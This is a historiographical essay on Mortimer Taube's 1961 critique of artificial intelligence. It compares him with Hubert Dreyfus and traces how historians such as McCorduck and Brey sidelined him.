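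Historians can check Taube's complaint about publicity by comparing what a project announced with what it had built. Bardi reads Taube as showing how AI researchers used promises of breakthroughs to win public and institutional support, whereas Delavenay had blamed the newspapers. One early case suggests that the researchers were partly to blame. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted in IBM's press release that machine translation in important fields might be achieved within three to five years.

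## Taube in later histories and his place before Dreyfus

Taube died suddenly in 1965. Histories of AI criticism usually begin with a paper Hubert Dreyfus published that December. Dreyfus went on criticising the field for decades, while Taube's book went largely unread until a few scholars returned to it in the 2020s.

### "The first extremist"

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the American writer Pamela McCorduck discussed the field's early critics in a part titled "Resistance". Its opening chapter, "Us and Them", is about 13 pages long. In her annotated table of contents, she wrote that the chapter covers "the first extremist", Mortimer Taube, and speculates about why AI provokes people to extremes. The next chapter, about twice as long, is entirely about Dreyfus.

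She was also hard on Dreyfus, calling him the field's bitterest critic and presenting him as a committed thinker who finds only what he expects to find. But she added that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same, and she acknowledged that Dreyfus had examined the evidence. Readers who first see Taube described as an extremist have less reason to expect an argument from him. The description also seems at odds with the respect Weinberg had shown Taube.

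McCorduck was writing about friends, as she made clear forty years later in her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019). In it she called Newell, Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, the founders of the field, "American geniuses all of them". She dedicated the book in part to Edward Feigenbaum, who had co-edited the anthology in which Armer sent readers to hostile reviews of Taube. She also wrote that the dispute over whether machines really think, the subject of Taube's book, "bores me". None of this makes her history wrong, and she based it on long interviews with the people involved, but it is a reason to be cautious about her verdict on Taube, whom those people disliked.

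McCorduck's verdict mattered because most later historians adopted her outline of AI's history, with a long prehistory of automata and logic, a turning point at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and then steady progress with some periods of doubt. She presented AI as the latest and most successful attempt in a long Western tradition of making artificial minds. Dreyfus's argument that the tradition had misunderstood the mind fits this story better than Taube's complaints about government money and defence systems.

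The outline also left out people who were no threat to the field. Simon said several times that AI's history went back almost to the beginnings of operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and business operations. McCorduck barely mentioned operations research, although Simon was one of her main sources. So an omission from her history does not necessarily mean hostility.

Skinner's *Building the Second Mind* (2012), a history of AI up to about 1960, includes a chapter on the field's detractors. In the preface, she wrote that the most prominent of them argued that AI could not grasp "the phenomenological nature of human perception". (Phenomenology is the philosophical study of lived experience.) She did not name him there, but the description fits Dreyfus much better than Taube, even though Taube's book appeared closer to the years she covered. She granted that the objection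 was true of early AI, but thought its tone too negative to be constructive.

### Dreyfus's report for RAND

Dreyfus came to the subject by accident. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), he was teaching philosophy at MIT when his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. He discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, which then hired him to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. Newell and Simon criticised his report vigorously, and RAND released it over their objections. Taube, by contrast, had written as the head of an information retrieval company, and no AI laboratory or sponsor had asked for his opinion.

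Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the field's record in games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in each. For example, in 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Hao Wang's program, which used none, then proved all 52 in under five minutes. Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems of organising GPS and similar programs were still unsolved to some extent. Herbert Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and those three years had passed by the time Dreyfus wrote.

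Dreyfus also documented a pattern that Taube had described in general terms, in which a claim that could be true becomes one that everyone accepts. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that their chess program still had bugs but was good in the opening. A year later Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that machines could answer a master's moves correctly until some point in the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 35 moves. Dreyfus supplied the names, dates and quotations that Taube's complaint about the literature needed, so a reader could check his case.

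Dreyfus had a theory of why the programs got stuck, too. He described three things that people do and that digital computers, in his view, cannot:

- **Fringe consciousness** is a dim awareness of what lies outside the centre of attention. A chess player takes in the whole board this way and zeroes in on a promising area before counting out any moves.
- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to see what matters in a problem and what is incidental, where a program must proceed by trial and error.
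- **Ambiguity tolerance** lets a listener understand a sentence from its context without going through every possible reading.

He concluded that digital computers could handle simple formal systems such as logic, tic-tac-toe and checkers, but that chess and open-ended activities such as understanding ordinary language would require an entirely different kind of machine. He was wrong about chess, since Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was a digital computer.

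### Where the two critics agreed

Taube and Dreyfus both held that explicit rules cannot capture how people understand a situation. Both also rejected the idea, which Armer defended, that people and machines lie on one continuum of intelligence. They agreed, too, about what computers were good for. Dreyfus wanted people and machines to share work, as when a translator uses a mechanical dictionary, and Taube's indexing system already divided work this way.

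Taube and Dreyfus came from different philosophical traditions. According to Brey, Dreyfus drew on phenomenologists such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Bardi stresses that Taube trained in analytic philosophy and engaged with its leading writers on language and logic, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, W. V. Quine and Alfred Tarski. This contrast slightly oversimplifies Taube's background, since he also took a great deal from Whitehead.

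Dreyfus made a narrower claim than Taube, who rejected the doctrine of man-machine identity altogether. Dreyfus argued only against digital computers, and allowed that another kind of machine might one day be intelligent, although the only existing model for it was the human brain. He was also kinder about the work already done, which Taube had compared to phrenology. Dreyfus compared it to a crucial experiment, and thought its failures were valuable evidence that not all thinking breaks down into separate, definite steps.

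### Alchemy twice

Taube and Dreyfus both compared AI to alchemy, and Garvey believes that Dreyfus arrived at the comparison independently. Taube's book is not among the 43 entries in the bibliography of Dreyfus's paper, and Taube is not in the index of the 1972 book in which Dreyfus expanded his case. However, the first entry in the paper's bibliography is Armer's essay, which Dreyfus quotes. Armer had dealt with Taube's book in his opening footnote and discussed one of Taube's remarks about chess. Dreyfus had therefore probably seen Taube's name, even if he had not read the book.

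The two comparisons are different enough to make Garvey's view plausible. Taube mentioned alchemy only in passing, as one discredited science among several. Dreyfus described how the alchemists went wrong. Their success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold by similar means. People eventually made gold from lead, but only by working on the nucleus of the atom. Dreyfus meant that early success can keep researchers working at the wrong level. His comparison is more useful than Taube's because it identifies a particular mistake that AI researchers might be making.

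### Who was first?

Brey calls Dreyfus's report "the first detailed critique of AI to be published". Going by dates, he is mistaken, because Taube's book had come out four years earlier. It was longer than the report and also dealt with particular lines of research. One could defend Brey by stressing "detailed", since Dreyfus compared claims with results program by program and Taube relied much more on general arguments. But a reader of Brey's sentence would not guess that a book like Taube's existed.

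Dreyfus encouraged the same impression. In his introduction, he complained that analytic philosophers were debating whether a perfect robot would be conscious, while moralists and theologians were declaring love and creativity beyond any machine. He said nobody was asking how far one could program a digital computer to do simple things such as playing games or reading sentences. "Philosophers have failed to raise this modest question," he wrote. Taube, who had a doctorate in philosophy, had raised it by asking whether a computer could translate a sentence or learn to play chess, though his answers had serious faults.

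The mathematician Richard Bellman had criticised the field before Taube, in 1958, and Stuart Dreyfus published a criticism in 1962, three years before his brother did. Taube can claim priority for writing a whole book on the subject and for questioning the field's funding and publicity along with its ideas.

### Papert's rebuttal

Dreyfus got a much fuller answer than Taube did. In January 1968, Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, drafted a memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which devoted three chapters to Dreyfus's errors. Papert (1968) began by saying that Dreyfus had "revived the old game" of producing curious arguments for and against AI. He evidently knew that others had made such arguments before, but neither his preface nor his chapter headings mention Taube.

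Papert's main charge was technical incompetence. Dreyfus assumed, for instance, that a computer must look through a long list item by item, and drew general conclusions from how long that would take. Programmers knew faster methods. Papert thought it typical of Dreyfus to infer, when one method failed, that the problem had no solution. Dreyfus also ignored the size of computers, and judged every possible machine by the small ones of the first decade. Papert found his charge of stagnation no better founded. As a field matures, it moves from building complete machines to working on specific technical problems, so an amateur who looks only for finished machines will mistake progress for a standstill.

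Taube is open to some of the same objections. His argument against machine translation, for instance, ruled out only one method. But Papert's reply does not refute everything either critic said. Papert defended Simon's papers as models of self-criticism and called the accusations against Simon unfounded, yet he conceded that "many people have said many silly things" about AI. Taube's complaint about the literature was partly about those people.

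Papert said he responded to Dreyfus because too many people were praising Dreyfus's papers just because they liked the conclusions, which Papert called banal and said his Aunt Agatha held just as firmly. Dreyfus was also a colleague at MIT, which made him hard to ignore. He had also given his opponents a good story by losing a game of chess to a computer while his paper was in press. Papert told the story in 1968, and McCorduck repeated it in 1979.

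### Taube's return

Scholars have returned to Taube for different reasons. Garvey focuses on his attack on GPS, treating it as an early study of how scientists build up a fact by citing one another. If several papers call a program a thinking machine and each cites the others, the description can seem established without any new evidence. Garvey concludes that much of Taube's criticism still applies despite technical changes in AI. This conclusion is easier to accept for Taube's remarks about publicity than for his claim that nobody would mechanise translation.

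Garvey also writes as an advocate of AI criticism and hopes that others will continue what Taube began. He calls the book a masterpiece and says that AI's pioneers were defrauding their funders, their colleagues and the public. Taube was more careful. He supposed, as Garvey acknowledges, that the researchers believed they were doing science, in which case they were not committing fraud.

Bardi, a historian of science, presents Taube as a critic of science in general. He compares Taube with Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it, and with Thomas Kuhn, who stressed the role of scientific communities in deciding what to accept. The comparison with Popper fits Taube's complaint about explanations that merely could be true. But Taube's own denial that a machine plays chess fails Popper's test, since no move the machine makes could prove him wrong. Bardi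 also applies the critique to quantum computing and genetic engineering. Taube's concern about spending public money on promises can apply to those fields, but his arguments about language can't.

Vieira and Karpinski focus mainly on Taube's work as a librarian. They reviewed 52 documents that he or his company produced between 1936 and 1965. Their year-by-year survey skips *Computers and Common Sense* and describes an article on documentation for 1961 instead. Bardi credits them with arguing that Taube foresaw the limits of a mechanistic approach to intelligence, but this overstates their argument. They do list, among Taube's five main theses, the claim that machines cannot think because they can treat human language only as a code.

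They also found a likely source of that conviction in his own work. Six years before he published a book saying that no machine could deal with meaning, Taube had tried to get one to do so. In 1955 he hoped to develop a single method for searching by association, which would bring up related documents as well as those with matching index terms. He never managed it, and he came to think that such a search is really for ideas, while machines commonly search only for documents.

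### Why readers forgot him

Garvey attributes the neglect of Taube largely to historians. He argues that people close to the field wrote most of its history and recognised only two critics as worth noting, Dreyfus and John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. McCorduck's friendships and her label for Taube lend this some support, but she did name him, and put him ahead of Dreyfus. Some historians who left Taube out had no wish to protect AI. Brey, for example, writes sympathetically about Dreyfus, the field's best-known opponent. Insiders' hostility alone also doesn't explain the neglect, since Newell and Simon objected to the release of Dreyfus's report and historians still discuss him.

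The tone of Taube's book is not a good explanation either. Dreyfus put alchemy in his title, accused researchers of producing "intellectual smog" and said that their continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. Papert found some of Dreyfus's charges almost defamatory. The insults seem to have helped Dreyfus by provoking replies.

Later events do not explain why Taube's reputation fared worse than Dreyfus's. When McCorduck called Taube an extremist, machine translation had produced little beyond translated weather forecasts. Dreyfus kept his reputation even after computers had learned to play chess well.

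Taube's death mattered more, since he could not answer his critics, revise his arguments or respond to new programs. Even so, he seems to have turned from AI back to his own field before he died. The papers that Vieira and Karpinski describe from his last four years deal with indexing codes, retrieval machines, thesauri and the training of librarians. He was still a critic of science, and in 1965 he attacked the "pseudo-mathematics" that colleagues used to measure the relevance of search results.

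Dreyfus continued his criticism for decades, publishing *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and a further book with his brother in 1986. In a revision of the first book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) could describe the original as "a view of a bygone period of history". He also gave researchers ideas they could use. Brey reports that many influential researchers came to accept his criticisms and drew on phenomenology in their own work. By contrast, Taube's theory of meaning served mainly to show what machines could not do, so a researcher who accepted it would have had little reason to build anything.
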